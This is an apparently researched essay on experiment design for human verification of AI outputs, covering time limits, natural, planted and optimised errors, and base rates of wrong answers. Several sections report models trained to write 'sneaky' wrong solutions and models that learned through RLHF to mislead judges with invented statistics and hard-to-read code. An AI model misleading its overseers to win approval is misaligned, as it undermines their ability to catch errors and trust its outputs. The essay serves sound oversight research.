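- Judges pressed a button to start and had 45 seconds to choose "True" or "False". They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if time ran out.
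- Pay depended on completing the work, and judges never learned whether they had been right. Nobody worked for more than four hours, to limit practice and fatigue.
- The researchers removed four judges whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

This produced 15,983 judgements, or roughly 200 per judge. Removing judges who perform at chance makes sense if they weren't trying, but a deadline can also make a slow, careful reader perform at chance. With only four exclusions, the effect here was probably small.

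The paper plots accuracy and time at each stage and describes the changes in words:

| Source of the solutions | Judges' accuracy | Time to reach a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Reliably told correct from wrong | Starting point for comparison |
| Training for correct answers only | Noticeably lower | Noticeably longer |
| Successive rounds of checkability training | Rose, ending level with the starting model | Fell |

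After the model was trained only for correct answers, judges' accuracy fell most on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that overall, judges made "nearly twice as many errors" on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The judging times probably understate how much harder the highly optimised solutions were to check, because they cover only correct verdicts and judges had to stop at 45 seconds.

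### A claim that rests on the pilot

The paper's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging "sneaky" solutions as training went on. These were wrong solutions that the model wrote when it was rewarded for fooling the smaller model. The main study didn't include any sneaky solutions, so this claim rests entirely on an earlier pilot in which ten judges had one minute per solution.

The pilot presented solutions in order of training round, earliest first, over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. They label the relevant graph as coming from a potentially flawed study, but the abstract does not include this warning.

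The whole decline in accuracy in later rounds could be due to judges getting tired or bored. If judges instead improved with practice, the real decline was steeper than the graph shows. The design can't distinguish these possibilities, but shuffling the solutions would have done so with no extra work.

Kirchner et al. have other evidence that the sneaky solutions became subtler. When GPT-4 rated the validity of short portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed poor, as if the mistakes were becoming more isolated. These ratings make the claim about people more believable, but they measure only what GPT-4 noticed.

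### When the answer key and the instructions disagree

Judges in the main study were instructed to evaluate "the validity of the whole solution", but the answer key was a program that checked only whether the final answer matched the known one. A judge who followed the instructions and rejected a solution with bad reasoning but a correct final answer would therefore be marked wrong.

Suppose judges assess whole solutions perfectly and half of the solutions have the correct final answer. If 5% of that half contain faulty reasoning, the judges will reject them and score 97.5%. If training raises that share to 25%, the same judges will score 87.5%. The measured error rate would be five times as high, but all of the errors would come from the answer key, which checks only the final answer.

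Something like this may have happened with the model trained only for correct answers, since its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. The paper's example task shows how a solution can meet one standard but not the other. The task is to find the combined weight of some animals and a container, and the solution gives the correct total of 260 pounds but states along the way that "the pink frog is a green toad". Judges were told to be lenient about language, which should have prevented most rejections over a slip like this, but not over a step that made no mathematical sense.

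Part of the measured loss of checkability could therefore come from judges correctly rejecting bad reasoning. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking judges only whether the final answer is correct. If the reasoning matters too, someone with enough time and expertise has to grade it.

### How a deadline penalises length

A judge who reads about 240 words a minute would spend all of a 45-second limit reading 180 words, with no time left to check anything. This speed is a rough assumption for ordinary prose, and people usually read mathematics more slowly. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a scheme that uses response times to tell AI agents from people, assumes a similar reading speed of about five tokens a second.

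The animal problem and its solution come to roughly 240 words without the arithmetic, so a judge would need about a minute to read them once. The 45-second limit was deliberately shorter than that, and the instructions included the warning that "you might not have time to read or assess everything". A debate transcript at Khan and colleagues' 900-word limit would take three minutes and 45 seconds to read, so a judge would get through a fifth of it in 45 seconds.

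A time limit can produce different scores for formats that are equally easy to check. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time when they finish reading and 50% of the time when they have to guess. If they always finish the short format but finish the long one only 60% of the time, they will score 90% on the short format and 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% on the long one. The 16-point gap arises because judges run out of time, not because of how either format organises its argument. Real judges would skim or jump to the end, so the gap might be smaller, but it would probably still favour the shorter text.

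Length is a serious alternative explanation for some of the results in the 45-second study. The model trained only for correct answers wrote longer solutions during training because it began solving each question in several ways. Judges saw samples from step 7,000, and by step 8,000 solutions were reaching the maximum length. The deadline would have hurt judges' accuracy on these long solutions even if every sentence had been clear. Many of the later solutions were also unintelligible, so length is unlikely to explain everything, but a study with only one time limit can't show how much each problem contributed.

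Whether a common time limit unfairly penalizes longer formats depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If supervisors will have 45 seconds per answer in practice, a format that takes longer to read is worse for them, so the penalty is fair. If the question is whether a structure helps people find mistakes, the limit should include time to read each output. One way is to allow a quarter of a second per word plus a fixed time for checking. With 30 seconds for checking, a 60-word list of quotations would get 45 seconds and a 360-word debate would get two minutes.

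### Why one limit is not enough

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found that changing the time limit can reverse which kind of help works best. In the experiment, 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a water contamination dispute and write an essay on whether a city should accept the company's settlement offer. Some could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

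| Chatbot access | Mean essay score, 10 minutes | Mean essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The two groups that started with the chatbot did best with 10 minutes and worst with 30. The interaction between time and access was statistically significant (p < 0.001), although no two groups differed significantly at 30 minutes. Writing an essay isn't the same as checking an answer, so the study doesn't show that the ranking of output formats would also reverse with more time. But a researcher who tested only one of these time limits could have confidently recommended the wrong design.

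*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing verification. Participants solved logic puzzles with AI recommendations and explanations that were sometimes wrong. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure followed wrong recommendations more often when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision than when they got other kinds of help. People without time pressure didn't show this pattern.

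Not every experiment has found that time pressure makes people accept more errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and then gave them the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. Participants changed their decision on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. They were not significantly more likely to be misled by the system's mistakes when they had less time, but the system made only two mistakes at each duration, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

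Pathologists in an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues didn't abandon correct estimates for wrong AI advice more often under time pressure, but when they did so under pressure, their final estimates were further from the truth. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that an accurate AI assistant offset some of the harm from time pressure on reasoning problems, while a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people accepted AI recommendations more readily when they had more time. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a tighter limit will only make the same effect larger.

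### Piloting a limit

The best starting point is a pilot without a time limit. In the first of Zhi and colleagues' four pilots, 60 participants worked without a limit and took 20 minutes on average. The researchers then chose limits of 10 and 30 minutes, and used three more pilots to confirm that people found the first too short and the second ample. Parrish and colleagues also ran pilots, testing limits of between 60 and 120 seconds per question, and gave their judges 90 seconds.

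For a comparison of formats, the untimed pilot should cover every format, because the same limit can put very different amounts of pressure on each. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a measure by Ordóñez and colleagues that makes this easy to see. If a task requires time Tᵣ and the person has time Tₐ, the pressure they feel depends on

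(Tᵣ − Tₐ) / Tᵣ.

Suppose that, without a time limit, judges take 40 seconds with quotations and 90 seconds with a debate. A 45-second limit would create no shortfall for the quotations but a shortfall of (90 − 45)/90, or 50%, for the debate, so the experiment would compare unhurried judges with very hurried ones.

The untimed pilot also shows whether lack of time is what makes the judges weak. If they still miss most errors with unlimited time, the task is too hard for them and a time limit adds little. If they find nearly all the errors very quickly, the limit needs to be shorter or the questions harder. Hua and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their experiment, which found no significant effects. They think the faces were too easy to match, since participants were already very accurate before seeing the system's verdict.

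A second pilot can then test the chosen limits on new judges. The experimenter should record how often time runs out in each format, because accuracy alone won't show whether judges reached a verdict or guessed. At the longer limit, few judges should run out of time in any format. That limit may need to be much longer than the experimenter expects when judges have to look things up. Participants in *Confirmation bias* had 20 minutes to research each question online, more than 26 times as long as the judges of the mathematics solutions.

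In the main experiment, each person should work under only one time limit. Swaroop et al. first switched a timer on and off for the same 159 people, but once participants had worked under time pressure, they kept behaving much the same way without the timer. The difference between working with and without time pressure became clear only in their second experiment, which assigned each person to a single condition.

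## Choosing wrong answers: natural, planted or optimised to persuade

The false acceptance rate of a format depends on which wrong answers judges see. Experimenters get wrong answers from three sources, and each source suits a different question:

- A natural error is a mistake that a model made while trying to answer correctly. Natural errors give the best estimate of how well a format would work in everyday use.
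- A planted error is a mistake that the experimenters inserted or asked a model to insert. Because they control what the mistake is and where it occurs, they can find out which types of error a format exposes.
- An optimised wrong answer is one that someone selected, or trained a model to write, because it persuades judges. It shows how a format performs in something closer to the worst case.

### How natural errors are selected

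To collect natural errors, an experimenter can run a model on many questions and keep the wrong outputs. Nobody designs these errors, but the method used to identify them affects how hard the collected errors are to spot.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used programs written by ChatGPT. Some contained natural bugs that a contractor had noticed while rating answers, and others contained bugs that contractors had inserted. The natural bugs were less severe. They were also easier for people to find, because the collection included only natural bugs that someone had already noticed.

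There may be many such unnoticed errors. McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, so it isn't an estimate of how many flawless ratings were mistaken.

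Using an answer key also reveals errors that people overlook, but it introduces a different bias. The questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard, often for judges too. If an experiment's correct answers come from easy questions and its wrong answers from hard ones, the false acceptance rate partly measures question difficulty. Kirchner and colleagues limited this bias by taking a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem.

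Using an old or small model to get more errors may make every format look safer than it would be with a current model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to look for flaws in summaries written by models of different abilities. People found no flaws in under 15% of summaries from the weakest models, compared with over 30% of those from the strongest. Even among summaries that people had found fault with, those from stronger models were harder for an AI critic to criticise helpfully.

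### Where to find natural errors in 2026

Strong models now make very few mistakes on easy tasks, and even a fairly small model can make too few for an experiment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that every answer their model extracted from three news articles was correct, so they had to ask it for wrong ones.

An experimenter who collects a model's natural errors has to check the answer key more carefully when those errors are rare. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions correctly. The experimenter must run about 5,000 questions to get 100 wrong answers. If the key is wrong on 1% of the questions, it will also mark about 50 correct answers as wrong. A third of the answers marked wrong would then be correct, and judges who rightly accepted them would seem to have been fooled.

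Natural errors remain common in some specialised work. *OptArgus* (2026) covers optimisation modelling, the task of turning a written planning problem into equations and code that can solve it. Experts labelled 6,292 outputs from 13 models, including frontier ones. They found mistakes in the variables in 1,126 outputs, so at least 18% contained an error. But only 92 had a mistake in the objective, the quantity the plan is supposed to maximise or minimise. An experimenter who wants to study that type of mistake would probably have to plant it.

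Repeated sampling on hard problems can also produce natural errors. McAleese and colleagues sampled ChatGPT repeatedly on competition programming problems until they had both a solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. With enough sampling, the researchers could find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. At the time, correct solutions were the harder ones to get. With a stronger model, the same method can find the occasional failure.

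Another source is published work that someone later corrected or withdrew. The reason for the withdrawal can serve as the answer key, though it may do little more than identify a flawed lemma. The errors are also usually human, and someone has already detected them.

Whatever the source of the wrong answers, the task should resemble the intended use. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' errors on programming exercises with their errors on code from real projects. A much larger share of the failures on the exercises came from code that ran but gave the wrong result, while failures on real projects more often came from code that referred to something that didn't exist. Running the program would usually expose a reference to something missing, but a wrong result can look fine to anyone who doesn't know what the result should be.

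### How to plant an error

Planting errors takes more work than asking a model to make a mistake. A careful procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the types of error. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, used nine types in school mathematics. It is best to base the list on real mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) did this by sorting the errors reported in published corrections and then devising word replacements to imitate them.
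2. Start from a correct output and choose where the error goes. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, first had a model contradict randomly chosen sentences in scientific papers, but some contradictions affected a claim in the abstract and others a minor detail. They then mapped each paper's claims and evidence as a network and planted contradictions at measured distances from a main claim.
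3. Insert the error and keep a record of it. For *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of scientific papers with planted errors, a model had to introduce a conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings and that a reader could detect from the text alone. It also had to supply the original wording and an explanation of the error.
4. Match the wrong version to the correct one in length, format and level of detail. Irons and colleagues edited their wrong answers for this reason.
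5. Have someone check that the answer is really wrong, and wrong in the intended way. In a sample of 100 scenarios from *PersEvalBench* (2026), which concerns how assistants use personal information, 88% of the generated errors were of the intended type before correction.
6. Test whether people or models can pick out the altered outputs without checking the answer.

The fifth step can change the results considerably. Suppose judges accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, but 12% of the answers labelled wrong are correct. The measured false acceptance rate will be 0.88 × 30% + 0.12 × 90%, or about 37%. If one format has more of these mislabelled answers than another, the experiment will show a false difference between them.

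### Cues that give planted errors away

A planted error can be easy to find for reasons that have nothing to do with the format. Probably the most common reason is that the error contradicts the rest of the solution. Suppose a solution correctly calculates that a train takes three hours, and the experimenter changes "three" to "four" at that step but leaves the later steps using three. A judge can spot the mismatch without checking the calculation. When a model makes this mistake naturally, it usually carries the four hours through to the final answer. The experimenter can imitate this by having a model rewrite everything after the planted error.

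The wording can also reveal an error. Teo and colleagues asked people to assess 50 of their planted contradictions. Only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. A judge could learn to look for awkward sentences instead of checking the argument. One remedy is to make harmless edits of the same size to the correct outputs, so that signs of editing no longer indicate an error.

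McAleese and colleagues tested for cues in inserted bugs by training models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the bugs left no trivial signs. Larger models did better, but their result is harder to interpret, since a model can also detect tampering by understanding the code well enough to find the bug.

Planted errors can look authentic and still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators judged 164 of 196 faulty AI-written programs (83.7%) to be the work of human students. This figure means little without the rate for genuine student programs, because annotators who called every program human would have scored 100%. The annotators also rated the AI's errors as more plausible than real ones (mean 4.27 against 3.78). The researchers think this was because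 the AI wrote clean, textbook-like bugs. Two types made up 68% of the AI's bugs, while 28% of the genuine programs had errors that fitted none of the named categories. A format that labels each step neatly might therefore do much better on tidy errors than on messy ones.

### Do planted errors stand in for natural ones?

Saunders and colleagues used both natural and planted errors in 2022. They asked people to list flaws in summaries of long passages, with or without critiques written by a model. Some summaries came from a model, some from people who were trying to do well, and some from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

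In all three cases, people reported more flaws when they had the model's critiques. On summaries written by a model, they found something to criticise 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it. But that increase could just mean that people had become more willing to accept any complaint the model suggested. The summaries with deliberate flaws provided a clearer test because their writers knew what each flaw was. People found the intended flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers considered about the same share of the other criticisms valid whether people had critiques (71%) or not (73%).

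Two years later, McAleese and colleagues made their planted bugs harder to catch. Contractors had access to an AI critic while inserting bugs, and had to check that it missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The bugs were therefore partly optimised, though against a model rather than a person. Raters preferred the AI's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural ones. An experiment using only inserted bugs would have overstated the AI's advantage on natural ones.

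More recent comparisons have mostly tested models as error detectors. Teo and colleagues' review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. When they ran it on withdrawn papers, it identified the real error in 16% under a strict standard, or 26% if they counted any similar concern. They suggest that planted errors are easier to detect, but the difference may also arise because the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, whereas the system was designed for machine learning papers.

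*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that matching the types of error is enough. The researchers trained models on reasoning with planted errors, and for some models the frequencies of these errors closely matched those of natural errors. The trained models recognised planted errors well but did much worse with mistakes a model had made itself.

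By contrast, *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) found that models noticed natural and planted conflicts in retrieved company documents about equally often, but it included only 27 natural conflicts, compared with 282 planted ones.

These results don't support a general rule that planted errors are easier to find. In McAleese and colleagues' study, people found planted errors harder to spot than natural ones, because contractors had tested the planted errors against a critic, while the natural ones were bugs that people had already caught. How each set was made seems to matter more than whether the errors were planted or natural. An experimenter who relies on planted errors should include at least a small set of natural ones and check whether the formats rank in the same order on both.

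### Prompting, selecting and training

The easiest way to get a persuasive wrong answer is to prompt a model to argue for one. But the model often argues weakly, as GPT-4 did in Michael and colleagues' experiment. When Irons and colleagues asked a model to justify wrong answers, it sometimes explained why the answers were wrong instead.

Prompting can still be effective. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people trusted answers almost equally whether they saw an ordinary explanation or one written to make a wrong answer persuasive. But this result covers only trials on which people relied on the explanation, not those on which they rejected it and used their own knowledge.

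A stronger method is to generate many wrong answers and keep the most persuasive, as Khan and colleagues did with 16 versions of each debate turn. Suppose that 5% of wrong outputs would fool a typical judge. A set of 16 then contains at least one such output with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. A perfect selector would find it, but real selectors make mistakes, and some of the answers they choose will have scored well by luck. The experimenter should therefore measure the false acceptance rate with judges who took no part in the selection.

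Training goes further than prompting by changing the model itself. Rewarding the model for each answer that a judge accepts makes it more likely to write similar answers, so training can find methods that nobody thought to put in a prompt. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way to produce the "sneaky" solutions in their experiment, but a model may also learn to mislead people when its developers only wanted it to earn people's approval.

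### What happened when models trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training a language model on people's judgements. Asking a person about every output would be too expensive, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would approve of.

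Wen and colleagues compared people's judgements of a model's outputs before and after RLHF on two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text from QuALITY and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. In programming, the model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward after a pilot in which people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

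The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question answering judged the answers. They could consult the text and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They could write and run tests and had ten minutes per program. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

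| Task and reward | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF | All errors before RLHF | All errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Judges' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. For programming, the false acceptance rate rose by 18.3 points.

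The researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, a higher rate after RLHF might have meant only that the model's remaining mistakes were on harder questions. Each question in the question-answering task had just two options, so when both versions were wrong, they had chosen the same answer, and the increase of about 24 points must come from how the model argued. Programs can be wrong in different ways, so the programming result also reflects which bugs remained.

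The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, so the overall increase isn't due to a few easily misled judges. With only ten judges, though, the programming result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Judges didn't put in less effort after RLHF either. They used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

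The researchers also trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was correct. False acceptance rose much less, which suggests that the flaw in the reward caused most of the problem.

The judges' comments help explain how the outputs produced after RLHF misled them. Before RLHF, an argument might start in favour of one answer and end in favour of the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One included statistics that weren't in the text, and the judge gave these as a reason for agreeing. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so judges relied more on testing. One incorrect program passed all four of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the original collection.

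### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that much of the effect may come from an unrealistic setup that left the model with little to learn besides how to mislead. They don't dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

In question answering, the reward models never saw the text that the questions were about, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the start of each text. GPT-4o judged that this left out information needed to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. After training, the model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

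Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward. With the original setup, they also found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But when they used a newer model, supplied the full text and had the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but hid the text again, as in the original study. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only cause of the earlier fall. The test doesn't show that the arguments had become harmless, because a model can become more persuasive while accuracy stays at chance, and they did not repeat any part of the study with human judges.

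Chandna and colleagues found similar but milder problems in programming. Between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short. The model's solutions were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read. Nevertheless, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting texts short is common in popular training software. They withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions these choices and presents its setup as ordinary practice.

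The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would have effects this large. It weakens the finding about judges much less, because they did accept many more of the later wrong answers. A reward model that has no access to the text is also a convenient way to make optimised wrong answers for a checkability experiment, because it can reward only persuasiveness. The resulting false acceptance rates measure how often judges accept answers optimised in this way, and shouldn't be used as estimates for an ordinary chatbot.

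### Why rankings of formats can reverse

Two formats may rank differently depending on where the wrong answers come from. Consider a hypothetical comparison of false acceptance rates:

| Source of wrong answers | Step-by-step reasoning | Verified quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 20% | 30% |
| Optimised wrong answers | 60% | 40% |

This pattern is plausible. When a model makes an unintended mistake in its reasoning, the faulty step is often visible to the judge. When it misreads a text, it will tend to quote the lines that misled it, and those lines may mislead the judge too. But someone trying to deceive the judge has far more freedom in a chain of reasoning, where any step can contain a subtle fallacy, than in quotations that must match the source word for word.

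In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the more persuasive human advocates. McAleese and colleagues' results came closer to a reversal. They trained a critic mainly on programs with inserted bugs, and it missed far fewer of those bugs than ChatGPT did. On natural bugs, however, one version of the critic wrote critiques that could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, because it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers measured whether a critique caught a particular bug for the inserted bugs, but whether it missed any serious problem for the natural ones. ChatGPT had also had more training.

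### Optimising separately for each format

A fair worst-case test has to give the person or model writing the wrong answers the same chance to exploit every format. For a format f, let W(f) be all the wrong outputs that someone could write in it, and let a(z) be the probability that a judge accepts output z. Then

worst-case false acceptance in format f = the maximum of a(z) over every z in W(f).

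An experiment can search only some of these outputs, so the highest acceptance rate it finds is a lower limit on the true worst case. If the search is less thorough for one format, that format will look safer than it is.

Optimising a wrong answer in one format and then converting it into the others can bias the comparison between formats. Zhou and colleagues presented the same solutions as plain text, highlighted text, code-like steps and a graph. This design suits planted errors because it keeps the mistake the same in every format. But if someone has made hundreds of attempts to find prose that hides a false step, converting that prose into a graph may remove the wording that made it persuasive. The graph would then get a low false acceptance rate even though nobody had tried to write a misleading graph.

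The experimenter should instead optimise the answers separately for each format, with the same model and the same number of attempts or amount of training. Whatever selects or rewards the answers should be given them exactly as judges will see them. It also has to predict people's verdicts about equally well in every format, or the optimisation will be weaker in some formats. Wen and colleagues found that their programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

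Converted answers are still worth testing as a separate condition because they show how a new format might perform at first, against a system that learned to persuade people in the old one. If developers keep training the system on people's approval, it can learn to exploit the new format too, and answers optimised for that format then become the better guide to how it performs.

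## Setting the share of wrong answers and telling judges about it

Once experimenters have a set of wrong answers, they must decide how many correct ones to mix in. Good systems are rarely wrong, so experimenters usually make wrong answers much more common than they would be in practice. This changes how much each error rate counts towards overall accuracy, and may also change how readily judges accept an answer.

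### How the share can reverse a ranking

As before, with w as the share of wrong answers,

accuracy = (1 − w) × (1 − false rejection rate) + w × (1 − false acceptance rate).

Suppose with format A, judges accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 20% of correct ones. With format B, they accept 50% of wrong answers but reject only 5% of correct ones.

| Share of wrong answers | Accuracy with format A | Accuracy with format B |
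|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 90.5% |
| 33.3% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 54.5% |

Format A scores 80% whatever the share of wrong answers, w, because its two error rates are equal. Format B scores 0.95 − 0.45w, which falls to 0.80 when w is one third. B looks better than A until w reaches one third and worse after that, even though the judges' error rates don't change.

Changing the share of wrong answers can reverse the formats' accuracy ranking only if each format has the lower rate of one of the two errors. If researchers publish both error rates, readers can calculate the accuracy for any share, which they can't do from an accuracy figure alone because it applies only to the share in the experiment.

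### Nine wrong answers out of ten

Zhou and colleagues chose an extreme share of wrong answers. They asked undergraduates to judge ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of which contained an error, each of a different type. The students had no time limit and identified the faulty step in any solution they rejected. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats: plain step-by-step text, interactive text, interactive pseudo-code or an interactive graph. The interactive formats also added content such as a summary of the problem. Zhou and colleagues analysed the results of 125 students, after excluding four whose completion times were unusually short or long.

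| Format | Accuracy | Faulty steps found | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average in any format. A format could therefore have raised accuracy just by making students more suspicious. Checking for this requires the false rejection rate, but each student saw only one correct solution, which left about 31 judgements of correct solutions per format. If 25 of 31 students accepted the correct solution, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate would run from about 64% to 91%.

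But suspicion can't explain how often students found the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who rejected every solution and guessed a step at random would have found between 14% and 25% of the errors. Students found 66.1% with plain text and 85.2% with the graph, which is good evidence that the graph helped them find mistakes. The graph may also have led them to see mistakes in correct solutions. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the Least-to-Most format had both a high rate of located errors and the highest false alarm rate.

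The paper prints the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for accuracy, step-finding and time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to give the same value to two decimal places, so the researchers probably copied one result into the other two places. The result for time is the most doubtful, because the slowest and fastest formats differed by less than seven seconds on average, the standard deviations were around 40 seconds, and no two formats differed significantly. The main finding can rest on Zhou and colleagues' direct comparisons of the graph with plain text, which have separate statistics for accuracy (p = 0.003) and step-finding (p < 0.001).

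The researchers found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine error types when they looked at each type separately. They take this to mean that the benefit of the interactive formats isn't specific to particular errors. But each type had only about 31 judgements per format, so these tests could easily have missed large differences between types.

Zhou and colleagues used one correct solution and nine wrong ones because they wanted every student to see all nine types of error. A balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire the students. But the students didn't all need to see every type. Each could have judged five correct solutions and five wrong ones, with the types of error rotating between students. This would have given about 156 judgements of correct solutions per format instead of 31, but the judgements of each type of error would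 have fallen from 31 to about 17.

### Why people miss rare errors

The accuracy formula can predict how a format will perform at a different share of wrong answers only if the two error rates stay the same. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture, suggests that they may not. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for letters, driving hazards, items in baggage and signs of disease in medical images. When people check AI output, a wrong answer corresponds to a target, and a false acceptance corresponds to a miss.

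Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), expert mammographers looked at the same cancers in the clinic, where 1% of cases contained a cancer, and in an obviously artificial test, where 50% did. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test, according to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The settings differed in other ways, but the researchers point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

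*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were barely worse or better at distinguishing them from other things, but they required more evidence before reporting one, a shift that averaged 1.80 standard deviations. This average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Still, they expect almost any future study to find a shift in the same direction.

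Requiring more evidence before rejecting an answer can be sensible when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a judge notices a kind of odd step that is four times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. If half of all answers are wrong, the probability that this one is wrong is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If only 10% are wrong, the probability is (0.1 × 4)/(0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1), or about 31%. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should reject the answer in the first case and accept it in the second.

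But this means that an experiment in which half the answers are wrong may underestimate the share of wrong answers judges would accept in practice. Suppose that in the experiment, judges accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 20% of correct ones. In practice, only 2% of answers are wrong, so judges become more willing to accept answers. They accept 40% of wrong answers and reject 5% of correct ones. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 94%, even though they accept wrong answers twice as often.

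If judges became equally ready to accept answers in every format, the formats might still rank in the same order by how well judges tell correct answers from wrong ones. But the shift could differ between formats. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If people also miss rare wrong answers because their minds wander, a format that holds their attention could have an advantage that doesn't show up when half the answers are wrong.

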